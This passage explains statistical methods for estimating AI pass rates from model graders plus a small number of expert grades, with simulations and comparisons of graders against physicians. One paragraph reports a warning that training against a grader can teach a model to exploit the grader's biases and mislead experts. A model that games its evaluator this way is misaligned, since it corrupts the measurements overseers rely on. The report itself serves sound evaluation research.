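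The suggested value of λ is 1 for a strong grader or one half as a cautious choice, though λ can also be estimated from the grades so far. The estimate is updated only occasionally, since each change also alters which answers the experts grade next. One half works well here, with a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 4.0 when λ is 1.

The table compares the methods for the running example's grader and 100 expert grades, assuming a very large pool and accurate probabilities.

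| Method | Grades in the pass and fail groups | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, expert grades alone | 72 and 28 | 4.6 |
| Active testing, by expected loss | 30 and 70 | 4.6 |
| Active testing, by square root | 51 and 49 | 4.0 |
| Active statistical inference | 65 and 35 | 3.9 |
| Random sample, PPI with best λ | 72 and 28 | 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered active testing, best λ | 69 and 31 | 3.6 |
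| Proportional strata | 72 and 28 | 3.6 |
| Neyman allocation | 66 and 34 | 3.6 |

When a grader gives only verdicts, the more elaborate methods have no advantage over splitting the answers into two strata and taking a weighted average. To do better, they need scores that distinguish between individual answers and correctly identify the doubtful ones.

### Rare failures

Suppose failures are rare, and the model grader flags 5% of the 2,000 answers as suspect. Experts grade all 100 flagged answers and find 40 failures, which is 2% of all the answers. They spot-check a random 100 of the 1,900 unflagged answers and find no failures.

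The usual formula gives the unflagged answers a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero, which is far too optimistic. If their true failure rate is f, the chance of finding no failures in 100 checks is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when f is 2.95%, so the evaluator can rule out only rates above that with 95% confidence. The unflagged answers could therefore contain up to about 55 failures, or 2.8% of all answers, which is more than the 40 the experts found.

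This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of unflagged answers checked, provided the experts find no failures among them. To show that unflagged failures make up at most 0.5% of all answers in a large pool, the experts would need to check about 570 unflagged answers and find no failures. Finding more failures among the flagged answers does not lower the limit.

The spot checks must be random. Choi and colleagues derive what can be concluded from a set of grades without assuming anything about how the evaluator chose the answers. Without such an assumption, the 1,800 ungraded answers in this example could all pass or all fail, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

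An evaluator who has only 100 grades and wants to estimate the overall failure rate would be mistaken to use most of them on flagged answers, even though failures are concentrated there. Suppose 40% of flagged answers and 0.5% of unflagged ones are failures. Neyman allocation still assigns 73 of the 100 grades to the unflagged group, because it is 19 times as large. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample.

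### When the grader is too confident

Under any of these selection rules, experts grade fewer of the answers that the model grader is confident about. If the grader is overconfident, experts will check too few answers in the groups where it makes unexpected mistakes.

Liu and colleagues found that overconfident automatic scores can misdirect grading in systems that answer questions and cite evidence. They divided one system's 1,000 answers into ten strata, using an automatic score for whether the evidence supported the answer. In the top stratum, almost all the scores were close to 1, but people accepted only 77% of the answers. Allocating 250 grades by the variance the scores implied cut this stratum's share from 25 grades to 5 and raised the mean squared error of the estimate by 72%. When Liu and colleagues exaggerated the automatic graders' confidence, so that a probability of 80% became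 94%, for example, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests.

The usual protection is a floor, which is either a minimum chance of selection for every answer or a minimum number of grades for every stratum. Choosing some answers by the selection rule and the rest with equal chances has the same effect. The next table returns to the sharper grader, which grades 80% of the answers with high confidence. The evaluator believes that 99% of those answers are good, and the last column gives the standard errors if only 85% are.

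| How experts' 100 grades are divided | Standard error if 99% are good | If 85% are good |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the model grades | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Proportional, 80 and 20 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Neyman for 99%, 44 and 56 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Halfway between, 62 and 38 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

If the evaluator is wrong about the large group, Neyman allocation does worse than ignoring the model grader. The halfway allocation does almost as well as Neyman allocation when the evaluator is right and avoids most of the loss when the evaluator is wrong.

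Active testing with LURE weights needs a floor on the chance of selection even more. Suppose the surrogate in the running example gives some answer a 0.1% chance of failing. If the evaluator draws that answer first and it fails, its weight is about 285, and this single grade adds 285 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is unbiased only because, in most repetitions, the evaluator misses such answers and the estimate comes out slightly too low. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum chance of selection for this reason.

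Strata limit the damage because an unexpected failure changes only the average of its own group. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, moved to strata after LURE failed to beat random sampling on questions that models answer in free text. They have a smaller model answer each question ten times and group the questions by how much its answers differ in meaning. They add 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation before allocating the grades. The standard deviation of pass-or-fail grades is at most 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can fall below 60% of another's. Shen and colleagues similarly set a minimum for both the estimated variance and the number of grades in each group.

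The evaluator can also use the data to decide how strong the protection should be. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) consider a range of mixtures between selective and equal chances. They estimate the grader's errors, assume those estimates could be off by up to a set margin, and choose the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance. If the procedure finds the best mixture, the result in large samples is at least as precise as with fully selective or fully equal chances. Finding it requires some expert grades, from earlier evaluations or from the first part of the current one, so an evaluator with only 100 grades may do better to fix the mixture in advance.

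## Simulations: whether the error bars hold with few expert grades

An evaluator with 100 expert grades must use the same grades to estimate the pass rate, choose the weight λ on the model grades, and calculate the standard error. This reuse is harmless in a large enough sample, but the proofs don't establish how large the sample must be. Researchers have studied this with exact formulas and with simulations, in which a computer generates thousands of evaluations with a known true answer and counts how often the 95% intervals contain it.

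### Pass rates near 100%

Some of the problems with error bars arise even without model grades. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. For the running example's pass rate of 70%, the interval contains the true rate 95% of the time even with only 20 expert grades. But if experts would pass 95% of a model's answers, they pass all 20 in 36% of samples of that size. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, and the evaluator reports a pass rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero. Mainly because of these samples, the interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time. With 100 grades, this rises to only 88%.

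The Wilson interval fixes most of this undercoverage. It includes every candidate pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the sample. After 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. With 20 grades for the model with a 95% pass rate, it raises coverage from 64% to 92%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items to choose default methods for the software package evalstats. Some simulations used invented scores, and others used random subsets of real benchmark results. The paper recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, and Bonett and Price's method for the difference between two models on the same questions. That method adds two imaginary questions, one won by each model, and then applies the usual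 formula.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals in samples this small. The bootstrap draws new samples from the original one, where the same answer can be drawn more than once, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. Nearly every version gave intervals that were too narrow. For pass-or-fail comparisons of two models, no version reached 95% coverage even with 100 questions. If all 20 original answers passed, all 20 pass in every resample, so the interval again has no width.

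Bayesian intervals avoid that problem by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible the evaluator considers each pass rate before seeing any grades. If all rates are equally plausible, 20 passes out of 20 give an interval from 84% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's. The evaluator has to defend the prior, which affects the interval most when there are few grades. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price method had better worst-case coverage than a Bayesian method designed for comparing two models on pass-or-fail questions, and it ran much faster. For differences between scores on a 1-to-5 scale, evalstats uses a Bayesian interval by default. But that interval has no PPI version, so the package switches to another method when it corrects for a model grader.

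### What it costs to estimate λ

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPI++ intervals are sure to improve on those from labelled data alone only in the limit of many labels, although *PPI++*, the paper that introduced the weight λ, claims that they always do. With few labels, the estimate of λ is noisy, and the noise can outweigh the gain from the model grades.

Their result is simplest when both kinds of grade follow a bell curve (the Gaussian case) and model grades are unlimited. It can be written as

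variance of weighted PPI / variance of expert grades alone = [ m − (m − 2) × ρ² ] / (m − 1).

If the evaluator uses all n expert grades to estimate both λ and the average, m is n. With two-fold cross-fitting, where the λ for each half of the grades is estimated from the other half, m is n/2.

Weighted PPI is better than expert grades alone when the ratio is below 1, which happens when

|ρ| > 1 / √(m − 2).

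With 20 expert grades, the correlation has to be above 1/√18, or 0.24, for the grader to help, and above 1/√8, or 0.35, with cross-fitting. With 100 grades, the thresholds fall to 0.10 and 0.14. The running example's grader has a correlation of 0.61, which is above all four thresholds. By this rule, GPT-5.2's judgments of the Chatbot Arena answers, which have a correlation of 0.18, would start to help at 33 votes, or 66 with cross-fitting.

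If the correlation is zero, weighted PPI always does worse than using the expert grades alone. The best λ is zero, but a λ estimated from a few grades is almost never exactly zero, so it adds some of the grader's noise to the result. This raises the variance by 5% with 20 grades and 1% with 100. With cross-fitting, the increases are 11% and 2%.

Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance for cross-fitted PPI that holds for almost any kind of grade, including pass-or-fail grades, which do not follow a bell curve. The table shows the savings factors calculated from this variance for three graders of the 70% model, again with unlimited model grades.

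| Model grader | 20 expert grades | 50 | 100 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Passes 80% of good answers, 40% of bad | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The evaluator loses the value of about two expert grades in finding out that the coin-tossing grader is useless, whether there are 20 expert grades or 100. The loss is larger with good graders. When there are only 20 expert grades, the evaluator loses more than half of the savings in expert grades that the running example's grader would otherwise provide.

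### Intervals that are too narrow

A more serious problem is that the evaluator may not notice the lost precision. If the same grades supply λ and the standard error, the estimated variance with unlimited model grades is

[ estimated Var(Y) − (estimated Cov(Y, F))² / Var(F) ] / n.

The subtracted term contains a square, so it can't be negative, and the interval is never wider than the one from expert grades alone, even when the model grades at random. With 20 expert grades and a random model grader, the formula gives a variance that is on average about 5% lower than with expert grades alone, while the true variance is about 5% higher by the Gaussian formula.

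Reusing the grades also adds some bias. In the running example, the estimate is too high by 0.3 points on average with 100 grades and by 1.4 points with 20. The standard error with 20 grades is about 8 points, so the bias matters less than the interval being too narrow.

Mani and colleagues measured the effect by drawing small samples from a protein dataset in which predictions from the AI system AlphaFold had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels. With 20 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true average 87% of the time. Cross-fitting brought coverage back to the level of the labels alone, but its estimates tended to be less accurate. The Gaussian rule implies that cross-fitted PPI should help from 8 labels, but on these data it needed about 20.

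Gao and colleagues simulated an evaluator comparing two equally good models. Each trial had 20 to 200 questions with human scores and 800 without. The evaluator concludes that the first model is better if its estimated lead is more than 1.64 standard errors, which should happen by chance in 5% of trials. The table shows how often this happened in 10,000 trials with 20 human-scored questions. The correlation is between the differences in human scores and the differences in automatic scores. "Heavy tails" means that extreme differences are more common than under a bell curve.

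| Correlation | Distribution of the differences | PPI test | PPI test with the true variances | PPI permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Bell curve | 7.2% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | Heavy tails | 8.8% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.7 | Bell curve | 10.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | Heavy tails | 12.3% | 4.1% | 4.9% |

The false positives come mostly from errors in estimating the variances and covariance, since the test works well when the true values are used. The same test on human scores alone, which needs only one estimated variance, had a false-positive rate of at most 5.9%. The better grader does worse here because the formula subtracts more of the variance when the correlation is high, and it estimates that amount from only 20 questions.

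### Permutation tests and cautious weights

The permutation test in the last column uses no formula for the standard error. If two models are equally good, the difference between their scores on a question is as likely to favour one as the other. The evaluator therefore flips the sign of each question's difference at random, using the same flip for the human and automatic scores, and recalculates the PPI estimate, including λ. The evaluator repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often the flipped data gave a lead at least as large as the real one. If that happened in fewer than 5% of rounds, the lead is unlikely to be chance.

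The test is less likely than the formula to detect a real difference, especially with few human scores, although part of the formula's advantage comes from intervals that are too narrow. The test also assumes that the differences in human and automatic scores are jointly symmetric around their averages. With pass-or-fail grades, a difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a grader that favours one of the models breaks this assumption. Gao and colleagues simulated a biased grader, and false positives stayed near 5%, but they created the bias by shifting a bell curve, which keeps it symmetric, so their simulation did not break the assumption.

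Arawjo's evalstats package keeps the formula but estimates λ more cautiously. It pulls the estimate towards a target, also estimated from the labelled data, and widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in λ. The adjustment shrinks as the number of labels grows. Arawjo tried this correction with nine common statistical tests, each in 2,046 simulated situations with no real difference and various combinations of grader bias and noise. The false positive rate stayed close to 5%. Gao and colleagues found a rate of 12%, but their test did not allow for the uncertainty in λ, and their simulation generated its data differently.

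The package still does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, and it requires at least 50 model-graded items for a PPI correction. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a grader worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. The grader in the running example has a ρ² of 0.375, just below the 0.4 threshold.

An evaluator can also fix λ before seeing any expert grades. With λ set to one half, the estimate is unbiased, and the running example's grader has a savings factor of 1.56 however few expert grades there are, compared with 1.26 for cross-fitting with 20 grades. Fixing λ is risky if the grader turns out to be bad. With the coin-tossing grader, a λ of one half would make 20 expert grades only as useful as 15. An evaluator who has experience with a grader on similar tasks, but few new expert grades, may reasonably prefer the fixed weight.

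Skipping the correction is risky even when the grader agrees well with people. When Arawjo ran ordinary tests on uncorrected model grades, false positives on 1-to-5 ratings were most common at scores of 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures of agreement, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". False positives probably peak there because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks like a real difference.

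### Fitting the grader to the same grades

Coverage can be far worse when an evaluator uses the expert grades to fit a whole predictor, rather than just the single number λ, and then uses the same grades to measure the predictor's errors. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated this reuse with a population of 500 items, of which 50 had labels. They fitted a flexible curve to the labels and ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of two true relationships, one a wave with bumps and the other a nearly flat line with sharp bumps and dips.

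| Method, with 50 labels | Wave: coverage | Wave: interval width | Flat line: coverage | Flat line: interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 94.7% | 2.30 | 94.2% | 0.88 |
| PPI, same labels for fitting and correcting | 57.9% | 0.83 | 41.8% | 0.53 |
| PPI with cross-fitting in five groups | 91.7% | 1.97 | 91.3% | 1.77 |

Cross-fitting restores most of the coverage, but in the second case its interval is twice as wide as the one from the labels alone, because the curve had too few points to fit the bumps and mostly added noise. In this case, cross-fitted PPI was less accurate than the labels alone with up to 200 labels out of 500 and only matched them at 250, which contradicts Lee and Kim's conclusion that cross-fitting beats the labels alone in all their scenarios. They also propose a variance correction that allows a single fit. It gave similar coverage, but its formula must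 be derived separately for each type of predictor.

When the predictor was fixed in advance, coverage stayed close to 95%, even for a crude rule that ignored most of the pattern. An evaluator who uses an existing model grader without changing its prompt is in this safer position. Fitting a new predictor to 50 expert grades is probably a mistake, even with cross-fitting.

### Questions that belong together

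All the intervals so far treat each expert grade as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the 100 grades in the running example come from 20 patients, with five questions about each. A model that misreads a patient's file will probably get several of the five wrong. If r is the correlation between two grades for the same patient and k is the number of grades per patient, the variance of the average is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

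1 + (k − 1) × r.

With r at 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the 100 grades give about as much precision as 45 independent ones. The evaluator would report a margin of plus or minus 9 points when the correct margin is 13, and the 95% interval would contain the true value about 81% of the time. With five patients and 20 questions each, that coverage would fall to about 55%.

PPI has the same weakness. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) applied it to television news, where a face-recognition system identified the politicians on screen. The standard PPI intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. The paper's corrected version could reach 95% and still gave more precise estimates than the labels alone.

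To make the correction, the evaluator takes each graded answer's deviation from the average, adds up the deviations for each patient, and calculates the variance from how much these totals differ between patients. The evaluator also computes a total for each patient from the model grades in the same way, and calculates λ from the covariance of the two totals. The method still works if experts grade only two of a patient's five answers and leave the rest to the model grader, even though the graded and ungraded answers are then related and standard PPI assumes they are unrelated.

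These wider intervals reflect the actual uncertainty. However, the method's guarantee depends on having many patients, so 100 grades from 20 patients are still a small sample. The method also requires that all answers for a given patient have the same chance of going to an expert.

The margin of error therefore depends on how the grades are spread across patients as well as on how many there are. One grade for each of 100 patients gives the original 9-point margin. With five grades per patient, the same margin takes 220 grades but only 44 patients. If experts spend most of their time reading each patient's file, the 220 grades could take less time than the 100.

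### Assumptions built into the simulations

A simulation can test only the difficulties its designer includes. Gao and colleagues generated data with no difference between the models because such data are hard to find among real systems. The distributions they chose satisfy the permutation test's symmetry assumption, so the test's excellent results show how it performs when that assumption holds. Lee and Kim simulated a relationship with sharp bumps, which are hard to learn from 50 points. A smoother relationship would have made cross-fitting look better.

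Arawjo tests a wider range of cases by modelling the simulated graders on known faults, such as a preference for long answers. Some of the simulations also broke the requirement for randomly sampled human labels, which made the corrected tests less reliable. But the list of faults comes from earlier studies of model graders, and a grader of new mathematical proofs may make errors that nobody has yet described. Mani and colleagues avoided the need to invent errors by drawing repeated samples from real data, in their case the protein labels. Doing the same for expert grades requires a task where experts have already graded everything.

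The simulated expert's grades are also correct by definition. If all of an evaluator's experts overlook the same kind of mistake, a 95% interval can cover the average expert grade 95% of the time and still miss the share of answers that are actually correct.

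## Comparisons of model graders with experts, and of experts with each other

Experts often disagree. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, physicians judged whether AI answers met written criteria, such as telling the user to call an ambulance. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A low ρ² can therefore come from disagreement among experts as well as from a poor model grader.

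### Medicine

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most useful recent figures. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to the Japanese health system. For 77 of them, two physicians judged one AI answer per conversation against that conversation's criteria (997 criteria in total), and a group that included physicians then settled the disagreements. An answer's score is the share of available points it earned. The paper reports the correlation between each grader's scores and the settled scores, and squaring it gives ρ².

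Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, collected far more verdicts, on Chinese cases. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, graded the same answers from 11 models, and each group gave 82,500 verdicts. The paper doesn't tabulate the model grader's errors, but its pass rates and F1 scores are enough to reconstruct them. (F1 for passes is twice the number of criteria that both graders pass, divided by the sum of the numbers that each passes. The paper averages this with the same figure for fails.) The model grader, GPT-5.1, passed 36.9% of the criteria and the first group passed 51.0%. Their average F1 of 0.779 implies that about 33% of the criteria were passed by both, which makes ρ² 0.35.

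| Grader | Compared with | Grader bias, points | ρ² | Highest savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Settled verdicts, Japan | −5 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | Settled verdicts, Japan | −14 | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Settled verdicts, Japan | −9 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Settled verdicts, Japan | −22 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | First physician group, China | −14 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
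| GPT-5.1 | Second physician group, China | −17 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| Second physician group | First physician group, China | +3 | 0.30 | 1.4 |

The Japanese rows compare whole answers, while the Chinese rows compare single criteria, where errors have less chance to cancel out. For single criteria in the Japanese data, Qwen's ρ² is about 0.5. The Japanese figures are uncertain because they come from only 77 answers, and the 95% interval for Qwen's savings factor runs from about 1.8 to 3.6.

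All the model graders in the table are stricter than the physicians, and the newest commercial models are not the best. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card, did worse when allowed to reason first.

Training a model grader on expert verdicts seems to help. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 physician verdicts and tested it on answers from models whose answers were not in the training data. Its average F1 was 0.844 against the first physician group and 0.808 against the second. If it passes criteria about as often as the physicians do, its savings factors are about 1.9 and 1.6. That is a good result for such a small model, but an evaluator would need many existing expert grades to repeat it.

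### Professional and research work

Outside medicine, most papers report only agreement. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare AI work with a professional's work on tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and engineering designs. Each comparison took an expert over an hour on average. OpenAI trained a model grader for the 220 public tasks. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

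These two figures are close, but agreement alone is a poor guide to how many expert grades the model grader can save. Experts can call a tie, which counts as half an agreement if the other grader has a preference, so converting GDPval's figure to ρ² would require the full table of verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

*MKA* (2026) applied GDPval's agreement measure to 50 professional tasks in nine fields and found that the experts were nearly unanimous. *MKA*'s criteria are factual checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. Writing criteria this way removes much of the disagreement but limits the evaluation to qualities that can be reduced to such checks.

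Asking experts to approve a model's grades is a weaker test than having them grade independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts first scored answers to business cases themselves and then reviewed the automatic grading. They found 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the rank correlation between their scores and the automatic ones was 0.54. If the ordinary correlation is similar, ρ² is 0.29 and the savings factor is at most 1.4. The human graders agreed with each other about as weakly as they did with the automatic grader.

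*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI can replicate machine-learning papers. It compares several model graders with hand grades of replication attempts for five papers. The grader chosen was o3-mini, which had an F1 of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. An F1 score cannot be converted to ρ² without the pass rates. If F1 is calculated for passes alone, a grader that passes everything scores 0.83 when experts pass 71% of the items.

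Replications are hard for people to grade too. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers social-science replications, three human evaluators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, like Cohen's kappa, but works for any number of graders.

For mathematical proofs, the earlier comparison of small and frontier graders reports the average of each grader's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. This average determines Youden's J but gives only a range for ρ². If a grader averages 85%, J is 0.7, and the maximum savings factor is between 2.0 and 2.2 if experts would accept half of the proofs, or between 1.2 and 3.1 if they would accept a tenth.

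### Uneven agreement within one field

A single agreement figure for a field can hide large differences. Kim cites a study by Kumar and colleagues of 21 aspects of empathic communication. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 between experts and a model grader. If kappa is close to the correlation here, the savings factor is at most 1.03 for the worst aspect and 3.8 for the best. An evaluator who validated the grader on the best aspect and used it for all 21 would greatly overestimate the savings.

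The same thing happens with judgements of research. In *PRISM* (2026), after a model had graded peer reviews, 15 senior researchers regraded parts of the reviews of 25 papers. Kappa was 0.69 for identifying which aspect of a paper a comment addressed but 0.33 for judging how serious a flaw was. The model's seriousness scores were always within one point of the researchers'. *PRISM* interprets this as a sign that the disagreements are minor, but on a short scale where most scores are close together, a grader can stay within one point while predicting the researchers' scores poorly.

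*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) compared a model grader with 11 doctoral students on AI-written literature reviews. Agreement was 83% when labelling the key facts in a review and 66% when labelling how important a reference was. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) covered 20 datasets and also found that agreement varies widely between tasks and depends on how expert the human judges are.

### Biases that depend on the evaluated model

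A grader that is equally strict with every model leaves the gaps between their scores about right, but comparisons go wrong when the grader's bias depends on which model wrote the answer.

A common worry is that model graders favour answers from their own family of models. GDPval's grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. However, the lower agreement could come from errors in either direction, and experts also agree less with each other about the work of capable models.

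The Chinese medical data give a more reassuring example. GPT-5.1 ranked GPT-5.2 first among the 11 models, but so did the grader trained on physicians' verdicts. The two graders agreed less on the lower ranks. They shared only two of their top three models, and their pass rates for the same model differed by 8.7 points on average.

Graders are also known to favor longer answers, but specific criteria seem to limit this bias. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the correlation between an answer's length and the share of criteria it met was only 0.04. After they adjusted for the model and the case, the correlation between length and a related score was 0.21. Some of that is probably legitimate, since a longer answer can cover more of what a patient needs to know.

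Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested model graders for 12 biases, including preferences for long answers, confident wording and impressive-looking citations. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and added irrelevant features like these. To separate bias from poor judgment in general, they counted only pairs that the grader had judged correctly before the change. Graders of several types showed clear biases, though not all the same ones.

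These biases become more dangerous when developers use a model grader to train the models that evaluators later test. Zhou and colleagues warn that training can teach a model to exploit the grader's preferences instead of giving better answers. The grader's earlier error rates would then no longer apply, and new expert grades would not reveal the change if the new answers also mislead the experts.

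Verdicts also depend on the choice of grader. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three strong graders from different families compare pairs of HealthBench answers and record a win, a loss or a tie. In 53.6% of pairs only two of the three agreed, and in 8.8% each reached a different verdict.

The examples in a grader's prompt can change its bias. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a small model grade 200 answers to questions about videos, with four worked examples in its prompt. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 55.5% when two of the four examples were accepted answers, and 86% when three were.

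According to the published error counts, the first version wrongly accepted 40 answers and wrongly rejected 42. These errors almost cancelled out in the average, but its ρ² was only 0.03. The second version was almost 30 points too generous and had a ρ² of 0.07. Neither would save more than a few expert grades in a hundred. An evaluator who adjusted the prompt until the average looked right would have chosen the first version, even though it was the less informative grader.

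### What random expert errors do

The last row of the medical table compares one group of physicians with another. The second group predicts the first group's verdicts slightly worse than GPT-5.1 does. This does not mean that GPT-5.1 knows more medicine than the physicians.

Suppose that in the running example, each expert grade has a 10% chance of being flipped at random. Two experts then agree on an answer if both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree 82% of the time. A perfect model grader would agree with each expert 90% of the time, because only the expert's grade could be wrong.

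Noise in expert grades limits how much even a perfect model grader can save, as it did with the human judgments that Chaganty and colleagues collected. If experts' errors are independent, the highest possible ρ² equals the correlation between two experts. In this example the correlation is 0.60, so the savings factor is at most 2.5. In the Chinese data the correlation is about 0.55, which limits the factor to about 2.2.

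The flips also change the estimate. Experts would wrongly fail 140 of the 1,400 good answers and wrongly pass 60 of the 600 bad ones. The average expert grade would fall from 70% to 66%, because there are more good answers than bad ones to misgrade. More expert grades would only make the evaluator more certain of 66%. The gap between models would shrink too, from 30 points to 24, because the 70% model would score 66% and the 40% model would score 42%.

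The model grader also becomes less useful, although it has not changed. Its covariance with the expert grades falls from 0.126 to 0.101, and the variance of the expert grades rises from 0.210 to 0.224. Together, these changes lower ρ² from 0.375 to 0.225 and the savings factor from 1.6 to 1.3.

The 66% figure is right if the evaluator wants the share of answers that a typical expert would pass, but wrong as the share that are correct. For scores on a scale, errors that average zero add variance but do not shift the average.

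An evaluator who assumes that grading errors are random can correct for them. If two physicians grade each case and disagree on 22.5% of cases, this assumption implies that each verdict has a 13% chance of being wrong. Correcting for this would raise HealthBench's average pass rate from 77% to 86%. The correction is probably much too large. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagree mostly about borderline answers, which may have no correct verdict.

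Neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement a little, but most of it was specific to the case and hard to predict.

### One grade per answer, or several

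With noisy experts, it is tempting to have several of them grade each answer. For estimating an average this is usually a mistake. If experts give n grades in total, r for each answer, then with a large pool of answers

variance of the estimate = (r × B + W) / n,

where B is the variance between answers in the share of experts who would pass them, and W is the average variance between experts on the same answer. Only the first term depends on r, and it is smallest when r is 1. A second grade for the same answer averages out the experts' errors but not the luck of which answers were sampled. A grade for a new answer averages out both.

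In the example with 10% flips, B is 0.134 and W is 0.09. Grading 100 answers once each gives a standard error of 4.7 points. Grading 50 answers twice each gives 6.0 points, and grading 20 answers five times each gives 8.7 points.

Repeat grading becomes worthwhile when the evaluator wants the share of answers that are correct and has a larger budget. If three experts grade each answer and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the average estimate rises from 66% to 68.9%. With 100 grades in total, single grading is still more accurate, with a typical error of 6.2 points compared with 8.1 for the majority method. The majority method becomes more accurate at about 280 grades, when the 4-point bias of single grading outweighs the extra variance from grading fewer answers. Evaluators can also grade most answers once and have a second expert regrade a random subset, which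 at least shows how often experts disagree.

Repeat grading is also necessary when someone will act on the verdict for a particular answer, such as a proof that others want to build on, or when there are few answers to grade.

The evaluator should still spread the answers over many experts. In HealthBench, differences in leniency between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, but this corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 points between physicians. If a single physician graded all 100 answers, their leniency would add more error than the sampling does, and grading more answers would not reduce it. With 20 physicians grading five answers each, differences in leniency would add only 1.5 points of error.

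### When a grader may stand in for an expert

The argument for replacing experts with model graders is strongest where experts barely agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare pairs of research reports written by AI, with five experts for each of 10 pairs. Two experts agreed only 58% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. The sample is tiny, so the interval around the 68% is wide, from 54% to 80%. Still, an evaluator with only one expert per report might get better verdicts from the model.

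*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal test of whether a model can replace a human grader. The test needs at least three human grades for each answer.

1. Draw a random sample of the answers, with repeats allowed, and three human grades for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the three grades.
3. Replace one of the three with the model's grade and calculate alpha again.
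4. Check whether alpha fell by more than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the original alpha.
5. Repeat this many times. The model passes if the fall stays within the limit in at least about 95% of the rounds.

Earlier tests required the same people to grade every answer, which is rarely practical with busy experts. This test can be used without knowing who gave which grade.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompt. In most passing cases, replacing a person with the model raised the agreement. The result depended heavily on the task, and on some datasets every model failed. The test worked well on one image dataset with known correct labels, where it accepted 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as the people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

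About 100 answers, with at least 300 human grades in total, were often enough for the test. In simulations with 100 answers, it accepted 88% of the models that were better than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1.

But the test measures agreement, so a model grader with a substantial bias can pass it. Suppose experts flip 10% of their grades, and a model grader passes every good answer and 27% of the bad ones. Replacing one expert with this grader leaves alpha at 0.60, so with enough answers it would pass the test. Its average grade, however, would be 78% when the true pass rate is 70%. The running example's grader would fail because it lowers alpha to 0.51, below the test's minimum of 0.56, even though its average grade is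 off by only 2 points. With PPI, it would still save some expert grades.

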